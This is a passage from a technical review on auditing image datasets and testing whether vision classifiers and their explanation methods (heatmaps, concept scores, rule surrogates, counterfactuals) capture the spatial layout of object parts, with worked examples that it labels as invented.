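If b is 10 and c is 4 for the teapots and vases, the gain is 1.5 points with a margin of 1.8, which is compatible with no gain. If b is 140 and c is 20 for the towers and bungalows, the gain is 30 points with a margin of about 5.5.

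The antelopes and badgers show why the third classifier is necessary. *CALICO* (2024) lists a body, foot, head and tail for both animals, so part names barely distinguish them. Positions help considerably in the invented results, perhaps because antelopes have longer legs. An audit with only the first two classifiers would therefore keep the pair, but an image classifier can identify the antelope by the look of its head, without comparing positions.

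A researcher may be able to fix a bad pair of classes by matching images. With the invented spout counts, the 6 vases with spouts could be matched to 6 teapots with spouts, and the 20 teapots without visible spouts to 20 vases without them. Spouts would then be equally common in both classes, but only 52 of the 400 images would remain, and half of those would be unusual examples of their class. Matching lids and handles as well would leave even fewer images.

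If positions don't help, another type of classifier is worth trying before discarding the pair, because a classifier can fail to use the coordinates it is given, as one did on Li and Su's digit bags.

### Part annotations from 2025 and 2026

Annotation used to be the main obstacle, but *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides hand-drawn part outlines for 100 photographs in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including teapots and vases. Each pair of classes therefore has 200 images. If disagreements occurred in the same proportions as for the towers and bungalows, a gain of 30 points would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so the dataset is large enough to find clear cases.

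The dataset needs some preparation before an audit. Each class has its own part list, drawn from a public knowledge base and from volunteers' judgements, and one person annotated all 100 images in a class. A part might therefore be missing from one class only because it wasn't on that annotator's list. Merging the lists and having one person re-annotate both classes would fix this. About 46% of the images have only one or two outlines, which leaves few relations to measure. The photographs also come from ImageNet's training set, so most pretrained networks were trained on them. Testing an explanation method would therefore require new photographs, though auditing the annotations would not.

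*PARTONOMY* (2025) could help find candidates. Its software compares the part lists of two object classes to find which parts they share and which they don't. The paper uses these comparisons to write questions for models that answer in words, but the same procedure could search for pairs with identical part lists. Most of these pairs would probably be like antelopes and badgers, so the audit would still be necessary.

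*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) describes a way to reduce the amount of annotation needed by transferring part labels from a small annotated sample to other images. The method can produce rules about parts alone or about parts and their relations, and the paper shows both kinds for a bird, the bee-eater. Labels transferred this way would need to be checked separately for each class, because a detector that misses more beaks in one species than in another would create a difference that isn't in the photographs.

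CUB also remains useful because it marks the positions of 15 body parts in every photograph. But few studies have used new part annotations to test layout so far. In 2026, Tomczyk and colleagues evaluated their part-based explanations on eleven photograph collections, including CUB and an earlier version of PartImageNet, with ordinary categories such as bird species and car models.

### Realism or a known answer

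Natural images test whether a method works despite real variation. A handle may be behind the teapot, half in shadow or cut off by the edge of the picture, and a method developed only on flat shapes against a plain background may never find it. This is a particular problem for methods that report relations, because they have to find two parts. If a method finds each part in 80% of photographs, and its failures are independent, it finds both in only 64%. If it found each part in 99% of clean drawings, it would find both in about 98%.

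Photographs don't come with a correct answer to compare an explanation with. No written rule defines a teapot, and a network may use a spout, a lid, a tablecloth or all of them. Part annotations supply some of the answer. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used CUB's annotations to check whether the concepts in an explanation were visible in the image and whether their heatmaps were in the right place. For the type of model they tested, even the top-ranked concepts were often absent from the image, and heatmaps for visible concepts often covered the whole bird. An explanation that includes an absent part is clearly wrong, but even one that locates a visible part correctly may misrepresent the network.

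Constructed images have a known class rule and exact part positions, and they let researchers change one property at a time. The network may still have learned a shortcut, though, and constructed images don't necessarily test layout. FunnyBirds, which *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) uses alongside CUB, is a set of computer-generated birds with exact part masks. Its 50 classes are different combinations of 26 parts, so it is good for testing whether a method finds the right beak but not whether it reports where the beak is.

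Testing is most informative when it starts with constructed images and then moves to an audited natural pair. If a method can't identify "above" as the relation between two clean shapes, its results on photographs will add little. If it succeeds on the shapes but fails on the photographs, the part annotations can show whether it missed the parts or found them and got the relation wrong.

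## Checking that the classifier uses layout before explaining it

Suppose that in a version of the Picasso dataset, paint shows around the features of mixed-up faces but not normal ones, and a classifier learns to detect the paint. One explanation method correctly highlights the paint and reports no spatial relation. Another produces the rule "the nose is above the mouth", which matches the classifier's output on every image but is wrong about what the classifier uses. Scoring the methods by whether they report layout would rank the second method higher, even though its explanation is wrong.

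When both classes have the same parts, a classifier can't tell them apart just by detecting which parts are present. This doesn't show which other strategy a particular network has learned, so researchers need to test the network before explaining it. Most of these tests alter the images and record the network's predictions, so they don't depend on the explanation methods being compared.

### Four letters in a grid

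In *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, Jang, Sinha and Boix (2024; final version in *Communications Biology*, 2025) tested whether networks can learn to recognise layouts, and whether they still rely on layout when another cue is available. Each image contains four handwritten letters in separate cells of a five-by-five grid. In the "local" task, 24 classes have different sets of letters in the same layout. In the "configural" task, 24 classes have the letters L, M, N and R in different layouts, so the letters alone don't identify the class.

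The networks were given one example from each of four classes they had not trained on, and had to match another image, turned or shrunk, to the example from its class. Guessing gives 25% accuracy. The researchers trained networks on between 4 and 20 classes, keeping the total number of images the same. During training, they moved and shrank whole patterns and rotated them by quarter turns.

Three ordinary convolutional networks and four recurrent ones, which process an image in several cycles, all did well on the local task. On the configural task, their accuracy was lower after training on only four classes but quickly reached its peak as the number of classes grew. Convolutional networks can therefore learn layout when nothing else separates the classes.

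Networks trained on the local task, which was meant to test parts alone, also partly solved the configural task. Each letter in a local class had a fixed place, so a network could learn where M was relative to the other letters instead of just detecting an M. Jang and colleagues fixed this by randomly shuffling the letters' positions during training and testing. Networks trained on one task then did poorly on the other but still solved their own. High accuracy on the local task could not have revealed this problem, so it is worth testing any network trained on a parts-only control set on the layout task too.

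The researchers then tested the networks on letters that were not in any training pattern. Accuracy fell markedly on the local task, though it stayed above chance, and didn't change on the configural task. The new letters for the local task included L, which was also in the old set, but the configural test used only A, C, E and F. A network that had memorised pictures of particular letter groups would have failed this test.

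The configural classes appear to differ in which cells are filled, so the networks might have told them apart without tracking which letter was where. That would still count as using layout, but in a simpler way than the Picasso task requires, where the slots are always full and the class depends on which feature is in which slot. Replacing the four letters with identical blots would show whether the networks needed the letters.

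The quarter turns also limit which explanations could be right. If L is above R in a pattern, a quarter turn puts it beside R without changing the class. A rule that uses "above" would therefore describe these networks badly. An accurate rule would need relations that rotation doesn't change, such as the distances between letters.

### When letters and layout both identify the class

In a third task, every class had both its own letters and its own layout. Jang and colleagues trained networks on it and then tested them with only one of the two cues. The networks did much better with layout alone than with letters alone. The researchers concluded that layout is the more reliable cue when objects turn and change size.

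The images may have contributed to this result, because each letter came in 500 handwritten versions while each layout always used the same cells, so layout varied less than the letters did even before any rotation. Reliance on layout also depended on the network and its training. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet relied on layout more than a comparable convolutional network did. Networks trained with a standard classification objective relied on it more than networks trained to compare each image with an average for its class. We therefore can't predict from the images alone which cue a new classifier will use.

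The researchers also looked for units that responded to one letter set or one layout. For each unit, they took the 20 images that produced the strongest response and calculated:

S = 1 − H / log₂N

H is the entropy of the classes among those images, in bits, and N is the number of classes, here four. S for layout is 1 if all 20 images have the same layout, 0.5 if they are split evenly between two layouts, and 0 if they are spread evenly over all four. Units in early layers mostly responded to particular letters, and units in later layers increasingly responded to particular layouts.

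Tang, Chin and colleagues (2022), in *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation*, found an apparently opposite pattern, with four convolutional networks more sensitive to changes in a scene's layout in their early stages. The two results may be compatible. Each early unit covers a small region, so moving an object changes which units respond, even if no single unit responds to an arrangement. Anyone choosing a layer in which to look for relations needs to know which kind of sensitivity a study measured.

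In their last experiment, Jang and colleagues trained networks to recognise people's faces in photographs and tested them on computer-generated avatars. One set of avatars had eyes and mouths of different shapes and sizes in the same layout, and another had the same features with different spacing. The networks recognised the faces with different spacing notably better than those with different features. Networks trained on ImageNet objects showed no such difference, so the spacing changes probably weren't just easier to see. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (2024) reports that two face-trained networks of quite different designs detected changes in both features and layout.

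These avatars all have eyes above the nose and a nose above the mouth. A rule surrogate that uses only "above" and "left of" couldn't tell them apart, even if it imitated a network that could. The explanation method would need to measure distances.

### Older evidence that networks ignore layout

Before these experiments, much of the evidence suggested that image classifiers made little use of layout. Brendel and Bethge made their BagNets from the ordinary convolutional network ResNet-50 by replacing many of its three-by-three filters with one-by-one filters. This keeps the receptive field smaller, because one-by-one filters don't combine neighbouring positions. A BagNet's own heatmap is exact because the network's output is the average of its patch scores.

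A BagNet limited to patches 17 pixels wide instead of 33 still had the right label among its top five predictions for 80.5% of ImageNet pictures, about as often as AlexNet. Some of the useful patches didn't show the object. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

Brendel and Bethge also tested VGG-16 on scrambled images that roughly preserved the statistics of the network's features but not their locations. Its accuracy only fell from 90.1% to 79.4%, although the scrambling made the task much harder for people. The scrambling method was designed around the features of this kind of network, so the result is less informative about other kinds.

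In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder published a more direct test. They cut silhouettes across the middle, flipped one half from left to right and rejoined the halves, so a bear might have its head above its tail. This changes the overall shape but preserves most of the local curves. According to *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* (Jarvers and Neumann, 2023), people recognised the altered silhouettes less often than the originals, while the neural networks tested did equally well on both. The networks included a recurrent one, one trained on images with altered textures to make it more sensitive to shape, and vision transformers.

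The flip doesn't always disrupt a shape. In *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady State Visual Evoked Potentials*, Samet (2025) divided animal silhouettes into two groups by how much the flip lowered people's accuracy when they chose among nine answers. Accuracy fell by 34% on average in one group and by 1.4% in the other. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* points out that the flip changes nothing in a perfectly symmetrical shape. If a network's accuracy stays steady after the flip, that result is therefore informative only for silhouettes on which people's accuracy falls.

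Jarvers and Neumann raise a more serious objection. The networks had been trained on photographs, and black silhouettes were unlike their training images. A network might therefore use layout in photographs while only its responses to local curves carry over to silhouettes. In Jarvers and Neumann's own experiments, simple convolutional networks didn't combine shape information across the whole object. Networks with shortcut or recurrent connections were weakly sensitive to overall shape in middle layers but lost this sensitivity in later ones.

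Among later models, the best image-text and self-supervised transformers approach human accuracy on object anagrams. The transformer design alone doesn't explain this, because Baker and Elder's transformers failed the silhouette test. Assuming that a network ignores layout, or that it uses it, is now a poor starting point.

### Missing from the embedding, or not read out?

Many classifiers now start from an image-text encoder such as CLIP. One half of the encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other half does the same for a caption. The image half computes features for each patch of the picture, then combines them into one embedding in a step called pooling. The encoder compares a picture with a caption by multiplying their embeddings number by number and adding up the results.

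In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) tested where ten of these encoders lose spatial relations. They cut two objects, A and B, out of photographs and pasted them onto a plain background in four arrangements, with A to the right of B, below it, to the left of it or above it. They did this 300 times, for 1,200 images. The left and right versions have the same two objects in the same two positions and differ only in which object is where.

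The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the arrangement from the pooled embedding. The probes could tell whether the objects were side by side or stacked with at least 99.8% accuracy, but they could tell which object was on the left with only 46% to 59% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They failed at this even though the pair never moved, which meant that the absolute position of one object would have given the answer.

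More flexible probes did little better, reaching 61% for one encoder and no more than 59% for the others. As a control, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou planted an artificial signal of the same strength in the embeddings, and the flexible probes detected it at least 97.8% of the time. The information therefore seems to be missing from nearly all the pooled embeddings, not just hard to find.

The patch features still contain it. For an object named A, let sⱼ(A) be the match between patch j and the name, and let xⱼ be the patch's horizontal position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The researchers computed:

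m(A) = (1/N) Σⱼ xⱼ sⱼ(A)

where N is the number of patches. If m(A) is lower than m(B), the method places A to the left of B. The vertical version works the same way. Without any training, this identified the right arrangement out of four for 81% to 99% of the images, depending on the encoder, where guessing gives 25%.

Photographs of real object pairs gave a different result. Here the researchers compared the embedding z of each photograph I with the embedding of its mirror image:

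z⁻ = ½ [z(I) − z(mirror image of I)]

Any linear probe that tells a picture from its mirror image must use z⁻, because the rest of the embedding is the same for both. Probes on z⁻ distinguished "left of" from "right of" in 77% to 99% of cases. But when the encoders used captions to choose between a photograph and its mirror image, they did no better than chance. The researchers searched a million captions and found wording that worked for only one encoder, with a median accuracy of 68%. For the other nine, no caption in the search could recover the left-right information in the pooled embedding.

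Absolute position may explain part of the difference between the pasted objects and the photographs. In each matched pair of photographs, only one object moves, so the two objects together fill different places in the "left" and "right" pictures. A probe could detect that something lies further to the left without identifying the object. The images with pasted objects lack that cue. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou leave open why pooling discards the information. In a set of more cluttered photographs, the pooled embedding gave 48% to 54%, while the patch calculation gave 72% to 75%.

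### Explanations built on these encoders

Suppose a classifier is a final layer trained on the pooled embedding, and an explanation method locates objects using the patch features. The method may correctly report that the dog is to the left of the sofa, but if pooling has discarded which object is where, the classifier can't have used this relation. CoReX has a similar problem with the tissue network, which averages each filter over all positions. A classifier that receives the patch features can use such relations, so its explanation might rightly include them.

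An analyst who defines concepts with captions can make the opposite error. A final layer trained on photographs could use the left-right information in the pooled embedding, since probes can. But a concept score based on the caption "a dog to the left of a sofa" could be near zero, because the caption's embedding points in an unrelated direction. The analyst could then wrongly conclude that layout didn't matter.

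Captions are a weak source of layout concepts because CLIP's text encoder also loses relations. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* compared CLIP's caption embeddings before and after a single change. Changing a relation, for example from "on" to "beneath", gave an average cosine similarity of 0.992, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. Changing a colour gave 0.943. When the two objects were swapped, a probe could tell the new caption from the original only 57% of the time. The relation could be identified almost perfectly at the relation word, but pooling the sentence into one vector lost most of this information.

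Example pictures are therefore a better way to define a layout concept for a TCAV-style score. They should include pairs of pictures in which the two objects swap places, or the direction might represent where the objects are in the picture instead of how they are arranged relative to each other. If the swapped pictures yield no reliable direction, the relation may be missing from that embedding, and testing the patch features would show whether it was available earlier in the network.

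Training an encoder on captions that mention relations also does not guarantee that it uses those relations. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 encoders from scratch with different shares of relational captions, up to 100%. Average left-right accuracy was 50.0%, with no trend as the share rose.

### The checks in order

The first check is on the images, because a leak there can make every later result misleading. Training a BagNet or similar network on the dataset tests whether small patches are enough to identify the class. If the network scores near the parts-only baseline, patches of that size probably don't reveal the class. If it scores well above the baseline, either the images have a leak listed in the earlier checklist or the patches are large enough to contain part of the layout. The designer can tell which by repeating the test with several patch sizes and looking at the highest-scoring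 patches. A low score also needs a control, because the network may have trained badly. The same network should succeed on a version of the dataset whose parts differ between the classes.

A good BagNet score shows that a shortcut exists, but the classifier of interest may not use it. The remaining checks therefore test that classifier.

The researcher next tests the classifier on images that keep the same parts but rearrange them, for example by swapping the nose and mouth in a normal face. If the answer doesn't change, the classifier isn't using that difference in layout. If it does, the cause could be the relation between the features, their absolute positions or the editing. To check the editing, the researcher can cut out the nose and mouth and paste them back in their original places, which should leave the answer unchanged.

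Shifting the whole object changes the absolute position of its parts but not their relations to each other. If accuracy stays high over a wide range of shifts, the classifier doesn't depend on fixed places in the frame. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a network trained only on centred faces may do badly on any face near the edge. Reversing the position cue, as Kayhan and van Gemert did with their coloured blocks, gives a result that is easier to interpret. A network that relies on position then scores close to 0%, whereas one that is only guessing scores about 50%.

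The fourth check puts new parts into old layouts, as Jang and colleagues did with unseen letters. For faces, the new parts are features from people who don't appear in the training images. If accuracy holds, the classifier hasn't just memorised particular combinations of eyes, noses and mouths. If accuracy falls, the classifier may have memorised them, or it may fail to recognise the new parts. Testing whether the parts can still be detected one at a time helps to show which is the case.

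Finally, the researcher blanks the parts one at a time and then in combination. Blanking one part shows whether the answer depends on it. Blanking two shows whether they interact, because a classifier that adds up separate evidence satisfies:

drop(A and B) = drop(A) + drop(B)

The "drop" is how far the output falls when parts are blanked. Brendel and Bethge show that, for a BagNet's class scores, the drop from blanking several areas together exactly equals the sum of the drops from blanking each one alone, if the areas are more than a patch width apart. They then tested ordinary networks by blanking about a quarter of each photograph, once in separate pieces and once all together, and comparing the results. VGG-16 showed few interactions between areas more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper networks showed more.

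The two tower classifiers from the start can have identical heatmaps, but this calculation distinguishes them. One adds 0.5 for each window, so blanking either window lowers the output by 0.5 and blanking both lowers it by 1. The other outputs 1 only if two windows are stacked, so blanking either window lowers the output by 1, and so does blanking both. Its separate drops add up to 2, but its joint drop is 1.

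An interaction doesn't necessarily depend on layout, though. A third classifier might output 1 whenever an image contains two windows, wherever they are. Its drops would be the same as those of the classifier that checks for stacking. Only the rearranged images would distinguish the two, since moving the windows side by side would change the stacking classifier's output but not the third classifier's.

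### Two classifiers that both score 100%

The table applies the checks to two imaginary classifiers for the twelve-face task, both of which recognise every part perfectly. The position classifier accepts a face if the nose and mouth are in their usual places in the frame. The relation classifier accepts it if the nose is higher than the mouth and something is higher than the nose. Percentages are balanced accuracies.

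| Test | Position classifier | Relation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 100% | 100% |
| Nose and mouth exchanged in normal faces | Rejects all | Rejects all |
| Every face moved down by one row | 50% | 100% |
| Features from new people, usual places | 100% | 100% |
| One eye blanked in normal faces | Accepts all | Accepts all |
| Nose or mouth blanked in normal faces | Rejects all | Rejects all |
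| Both eyes blanked in normal faces | Accepts all | Rejects all |

Moving every face down by one row puts the nose where the mouth used to be. The position classifier then rejects every face, which is right for the mixed-up faces and wrong for the normal ones, so it scores 50%. The relation classifier's answers don't change.

Blanking parts one at a time gives the same results for both classifiers. The classifiers differ when both eyes are missing, but only because the position classifier never checks the eyes. A version that required two eyes in their usual places would reject those faces too, along with faces that have one eye blanked. Blanking can show which parts a classifier requires, but here only the shift shows whether it requires them to be in fixed places.

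A real network will rarely match either column exactly. It might score 75% on the shifted faces because it uses both relations and positions, or because it uses relations but detects noses less reliably near the edge of the frame. Retraining it on randomly shifted faces removes most of the position cue and makes shifted faces familiar. If it then scores close to 100% on new shifted faces, it no longer depends on fixed positions. It could still be using a sliding template, so the researcher should also test it on faces with the nose moved slightly, as described earlier.

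## Running the explanations and scoring what they say about layout

Once the checks have shown that a classifier uses layout, a researcher can run explanation methods on it. A useful test of each method should show whether its output would have been different if the classifier had used something other than layout.

### A heatmap of two parts

Suppose a classifier outputs +1 if part A is above part B, −1 if A is below B, and 0 if either part is missing. Several heatmap methods approximate Shapley values. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding that part to the image, taken over every possible order of adding the parts.

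With two parts there are two orders. Take an image in which A is above B. Adding A first changes nothing, because B is still missing. Adding A after B raises the output from 0 to 1. The Shapley value of A is therefore:

φ(A) = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = +0.5

If A is above B, both parts get +0.5, and if A is below B, both get −0.5. The heatmap highlights the same two parts in both layouts, and only the sign differs. The sign adds little, because the two values sum to the output, which the researcher already knows. The difference in sign also disappears if the heatmap shows absolute values, or if the researcher explains the output for the predicted class.

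An interaction term measures what the parts contribute only in combination:

I(A, B) = f(A and B) − f(A alone) − f(B alone) + f(neither)

The interaction term is +1 when A is above B and −1 when A is below B. It shows that the classifier depends on the two parts jointly, but not which relation matters. If A is above B and to its left, classifiers for "above" and "left of" have the same Shapley values and the same interaction term. If A and B are also equally bright, a classifier that ignores layout and outputs +1 for equal brightness and −1 otherwise has the same values too.

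The same thing happens with more parts. For the relation classifier from the previous section, the nose and mouth of a normal face each get 5/12, and each eye gets 1/12. The values are the same for a classifier that checks fixed places in the frame for a nose, a mouth and at least one eye.

### XAI-TRIS: scoring heatmaps pixel by pixel

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) tested heatmaps on images for which they knew the relevant pixels. The images contain T-shaped or L-shaped tetrominoes. Each dataset has 40,000 greyscale images, 64 pixels wide, with a background of random noise, smoothed noise or ImageNet photographs.

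| Task | What separates the classes | Does it test layout? |
|---|---|---|
| LIN | A T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right | No, each class has its own place in the frame |
| MULT | The same, but the shape multiplies the background values | No, for the same reason |
| RIGID | A T or an L in a random place, rotated by quarter turns | Yes, the layout of the four blocks |
| XOR | A T and an L in fixed places, with matching or opposite brightness | No, the layout never changes |

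The researchers trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network for all four tasks, and a linear classifier for LIN only. They ran sixteen explanation methods on images that all the suitable classifiers labelled correctly. They also included four baselines that ignore the classifier: two edge filters, random values and the image itself.

Two of their scores compare a heatmap with the true pixels of the shape. The earth mover's score treats the heatmap as a pile of earth and asks how far it would have to move to match the shape:

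earth mover's score = 1 − (average distance moved) / (largest distance in the image)

The importance-mass score is simpler:

importance-mass score = (importance on the shape) / (importance in the whole image)

The earth mover's score and the importance-mass score are both 1 for a perfect heatmap, but they can differ widely for the same error. Suppose a heatmap of a RIGID image is an exact copy of the shape, 18 pixels too far to the right. The largest distance between two pixels is about 89, so the earth mover's score is 1 − 18/89, or about 0.80. The importance-mass score is 0 because the copy does not overlap the shape.

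No explanation method was best in every test. On smoothed backgrounds, a Laplace filter, which only marks edges, beat nearly all of them on both RIGID and XOR. On RIGID with smoothed backgrounds, some methods scored noticeably better on the convolutional network than on the fully connected one, although the two networks were almost equally accurate (100% and 99.5%). Clark and colleagues advise caution about the RIGID results, because the shapes had to stand out strongly for the classifiers to learn the task.

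### Why a perfect pixel score isn't evidence about layout

The Laplace filter's output doesn't depend on the classifier, so its high scores show that a heatmap can score well on these measures just by finding the shape.

A heatmap that marks all four blocks of a T has an importance-mass score of 1. So does a heatmap that marks only the junction where three blocks meet a fourth, which an L doesn't have and which might be all the classifier used. The metric is deliberately lenient, since a classifier may need only some of the relevant pixels. This is a drawback for testing relations, because a heatmap can score perfectly while marking only one of the two related parts.

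XOR tests joint dependence. In one class the T and the L are both bright or both dark, and in the other they differ. Each shape is bright in half the images of each class, so neither shape's brightness alone predicts the class. A classifier can represent bright as +1 and dark as −1 and multiply the two numbers. Its outputs, Shapley values and interaction term then match those of the above-or-below classifier. A method that does well on XOR may still be unable to distinguish a spatial relation from a combination of brightnesses.

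### The 2025 follow-up on false positives

Smoothing made most heatmaps worse, which Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressor variables, features that have no statistical link to the class but help a classifier cancel out noise. Suppose one pixel contains a signal plus haze, and a neighbouring pixel contains only the haze. A classifier can recover the signal by subtracting the second pixel from the first, so a method based on its weights will assign both pixels the same importance.

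Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, proposed a correction called PatternLocal. It starts with a simple linear model that imitates the classifier near one image. It then replaces each feature's weight with a measure of how far the feature varies together with the linear model's output:

importance = covariance(feature, output) / (variance(output) + λ)

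The constant λ keeps the estimate stable. In the example, the output is the recovered signal. The haze-only pixel doesn't vary with that signal, so the pixel's importance is zero.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the question. The haze-only pixel does affect the classifier, and painting over it would change the output. Marking it is an error for someone who wants to learn which features are linked to a disease, but not for someone who wants to know what the classifier uses. Tests of layout are usually meant to find out what the classifier uses.

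On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal beat the other methods on XOR and RIGID, except that edge filters were as good or better on RIGID with smoothed backgrounds. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned PatternLocal against the true pixels of validation images, but several competitors had no settings to tune, so part of its advantage may come from tuning. PatternLocal also assumes that images are roughly aligned, which is awkward for layout tests because shifting objects at random is one of the main ways to remove leaks.

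The researchers also used brain scans with three to five artificial lesions. The table shows results for complete heatmaps and for only the regions or pixels with importance above 0.9. The distance error is the earth mover's measure before it is subtracted from 1, so lower is better.

| Method | Distance error, all | Importance on lesions, all | Distance error, above 0.9 | Importance on lesions, above 0.9 |
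|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 3.1% | 0.102 | 17.3% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 2.9% | 0.196 | 2.4% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 4.4% | 0.185 | 0.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 10.6% | 0.166 | 46.2% |

PatternLocal gets its linear model from LIME. On complete heatmaps, PatternLocal did slightly better than LIME and worse than every other method tested, including the edge filters. Above the threshold, PatternLocal had the lowest distance error, but integrated gradients put more of its importance on lesions, with very large variation between images. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods.

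The lesion classes don't test layout either, because one class has compact lesions, the other has irregular ones, and the program places both at random. On average, PatternLocal selected only 2.5 regions per scan above the threshold, so it must often have missed lesions. To show whether lesions are clustered, an explanation would need to find nearly all of them.

### Concept scores and "striped triangles on the left"

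Researchers call TCAV's concept directions "concept activation vectors". Let *a* be the layer's values for an image, *h* the class output as a function of those values, and *v* the concept vector. The method computes:

S = ∇h(a) · v

TCAV score = (class images with S > 0) / (all class images)

S is the slope of the class output in the concept's direction. The score uses only the sign of S, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one.

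*Explaining Explainability* tested whether these vectors can capture position. It trained a network on Elements, the dataset of coloured shapes, to recognise classes such as "striped triangles on the left". It then used three sets of example pictures for "striped", with the striped shapes anywhere, only on the left, or only on the right, and did the same for "triangle".

For "striped triangles on the left", the unrestricted examples gave high scores, which showed that stripes and triangles mattered but not where in the image they mattered. Confining the examples to one side revealed the location, because the left-only examples also gave high scores, while scores from the right-only examples often didn't differ significantly from those of random vectors.

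The researchers also saw this in the vectors. They measured the length of the part of the vector at each position in the convolutional layer's grid. Vectors from unrestricted examples had a nearly even spread of length on average, while those from left-only examples had most of their length on the left. This measurement is a useful check on whether a supposedly general concept depends on position.

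"Left" here means the left of the image frame, so the experiment tests absolute position. Testing a relation would require the swapped pairs of example pictures described earlier, with each pair placed at random in the frame.

A concept vector can represent such a relation, at least in principle. Suppose a layer has one unit for part A and one for part B at each of five heights, numbered −2 to 2, and a unit outputs 1 when its part is at its height. Give each A unit a weight equal to its height and each B unit the negative of its height. For any image, the weighted sum is:

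height of A − height of B

This is positive exactly when A is above B, and moving the pair together doesn't change it. But using this vector to explain a classifier can mislead us. If the classifier's output is the difference in heights, S is 20 for every image. If its output is the height of A alone, S is 10. Both classifiers get a TCAV score of 100% for "A is above B", although the second ignores B.

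Testing simpler concepts alongside the relation helps distinguish classifiers. A vector for "B is low" has S = 10 for the classifier that compares heights and S = 0 for the one that ignores B. But a classifier that adds separate evidence for "A is high" and "B is low" computes the same difference as the one that compares heights, so only tests on the classifier itself can show whether it depends on fixed places.

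Elements provides evidence that overlapping concepts cause this kind of error. In one version of the dataset, triangles were the only red shapes. The score for "red" was high for the class "striped triangles", although the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles and probably didn't use colour. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had become similar. "A is above B" and "A is near the top" could become similar in the same way if A is usually near the top when it is above B.

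Scores can also conflict between layers. *Explaining Explainability* measures agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means half the layers show a positive effect and half a negative one, and 1 means all agree. The average for Elements was 0.84, but 23% of concept-class pairs scored 0.5 or less. A layout concept should therefore be tested in several layers, especially since networks often lose positional information from one layer to the next.

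### Rule surrogates: changing the vocabulary

A rule about two parts depends on where the explanation method locates them. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes concepts in DINO, a network trained on unlabelled pictures, that are triggered by an object but active everywhere except on it. If the object is removed, the activity disappears. If a concept for a teapot's handle were active on the tablecloth, a rule learner might conclude that the handle was below the spout. CoReX is probably less prone to this error because it traces relevance back to the pixels.

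Networks that compare images with stored "prototypical parts" have a related problem. They usually draw a box around the best match for each part. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, altered only the pixels outside the box and measured how far the box moved:

location change = 1 − (area shared by the old and new boxes) / (area covered by either box)

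A score of 0 means the box stayed where it was. In one of their examples, changes outside the box also weakened the match inside it by 75%. Running this test before learning any rules would show whether the positions are stable enough to use.

The researcher can then compare the fidelity of rules learned with different vocabularies, ideally these three: parts only, parts with absolute positions, and parts with relations. The figures below come from a calculation for the two imaginary face classifiers in the previous section, assuming perfect part detectors. The rules are learned on the original twelve-face images. The second test moves half the faces down by one row. The parts-only rule always gives the classifier's more common answer.

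| Vocabulary and test images | Fidelity to position classifier | Fidelity to relation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Parts only, original | 50% | 50% |
| Absolute positions, original | 100% | 100% |
| Relations, original | 100% | 100% |
| Parts only, half moved | 75% | 50% |
| Absolute positions, half moved | 100% | 75% |
| Relations, half moved | 75% | 100% |

On the original images, adding relations raises fidelity from 50% to 100% for both classifiers, including the one that checks fixed places. The gain shows that the rules need information about position, but it takes the moved faces to show which kind. On the moved faces, the relation rule's 75% fidelity to the position classifier can mislead, because that classifier rejects three quarters of them and a rule that rejects everything would score just as well.

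The rules shouldn't be relearned on the moved faces before this test, because a rule learner using absolute positions could add a second rule for faces one row lower, and fidelity to the relation classifier would return to 100%. With fifty possible heights, it would need fifty rules, while the relational rule would stay the same. The number of rules is therefore worth reporting along with fidelity.

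Researchers should measure fidelity on images that the rule learner hasn't seen. Finzel and colleagues explain that when no rule covers an example, Aleph can add that example to its results without generalising from it. This raises fidelity on the learning sample but not on other images. A larger vocabulary can also fit the sample by chance, and testing on new images helps guard against this. As a control, the researcher can swap the lists of relations between randomly chosen images and learn the rules from the scrambled lists. If fidelity on new images stays the same, the true relations weren't contributing to it.

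### Moving one part until the answer changes

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the image that would change the prediction. For layout, the change should move a part without adding or removing parts. Such moves test a rule directly, because the rule predicts which ones will change the classifier's answer.

Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019) introduced LIME-Aleph, the block-swapping method described earlier, in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*. They tried it first on a single relation and then on towers. Swapping parts can show that their positions matter, but moving one part gradually shows more about how they matter.

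Suppose a rule states that A must be above B. The researcher fixes B and lowers A a few pixels at a time until the prediction changes, then repeats this with B at other heights. A straight line fitted to the results has the form:

height of A at the change = c + s × (height of B)

If the classifier compares the parts, the change happens when A passes B, so *s* is close to 1. If it checks whether A is above a fixed line in the frame, the change always happens at the same height, so *s* is close to 0. For example, with B at 40, 80 and 120 pixels from the bottom, the change might happen with A at 41, 80 and 121 pixels for the first classifier, but at about 100 pixels every time for the second.

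Raising A also tests the rule "A is above B". A classifier that follows this rule will give the same answer however high A goes, while one that matches a rigid template will reject the image once A is too far from its usual place. Moving A sideways tests the definition of "above", because a classifier may allow less horizontal distance than Rabold and colleagues do, or set no limit.

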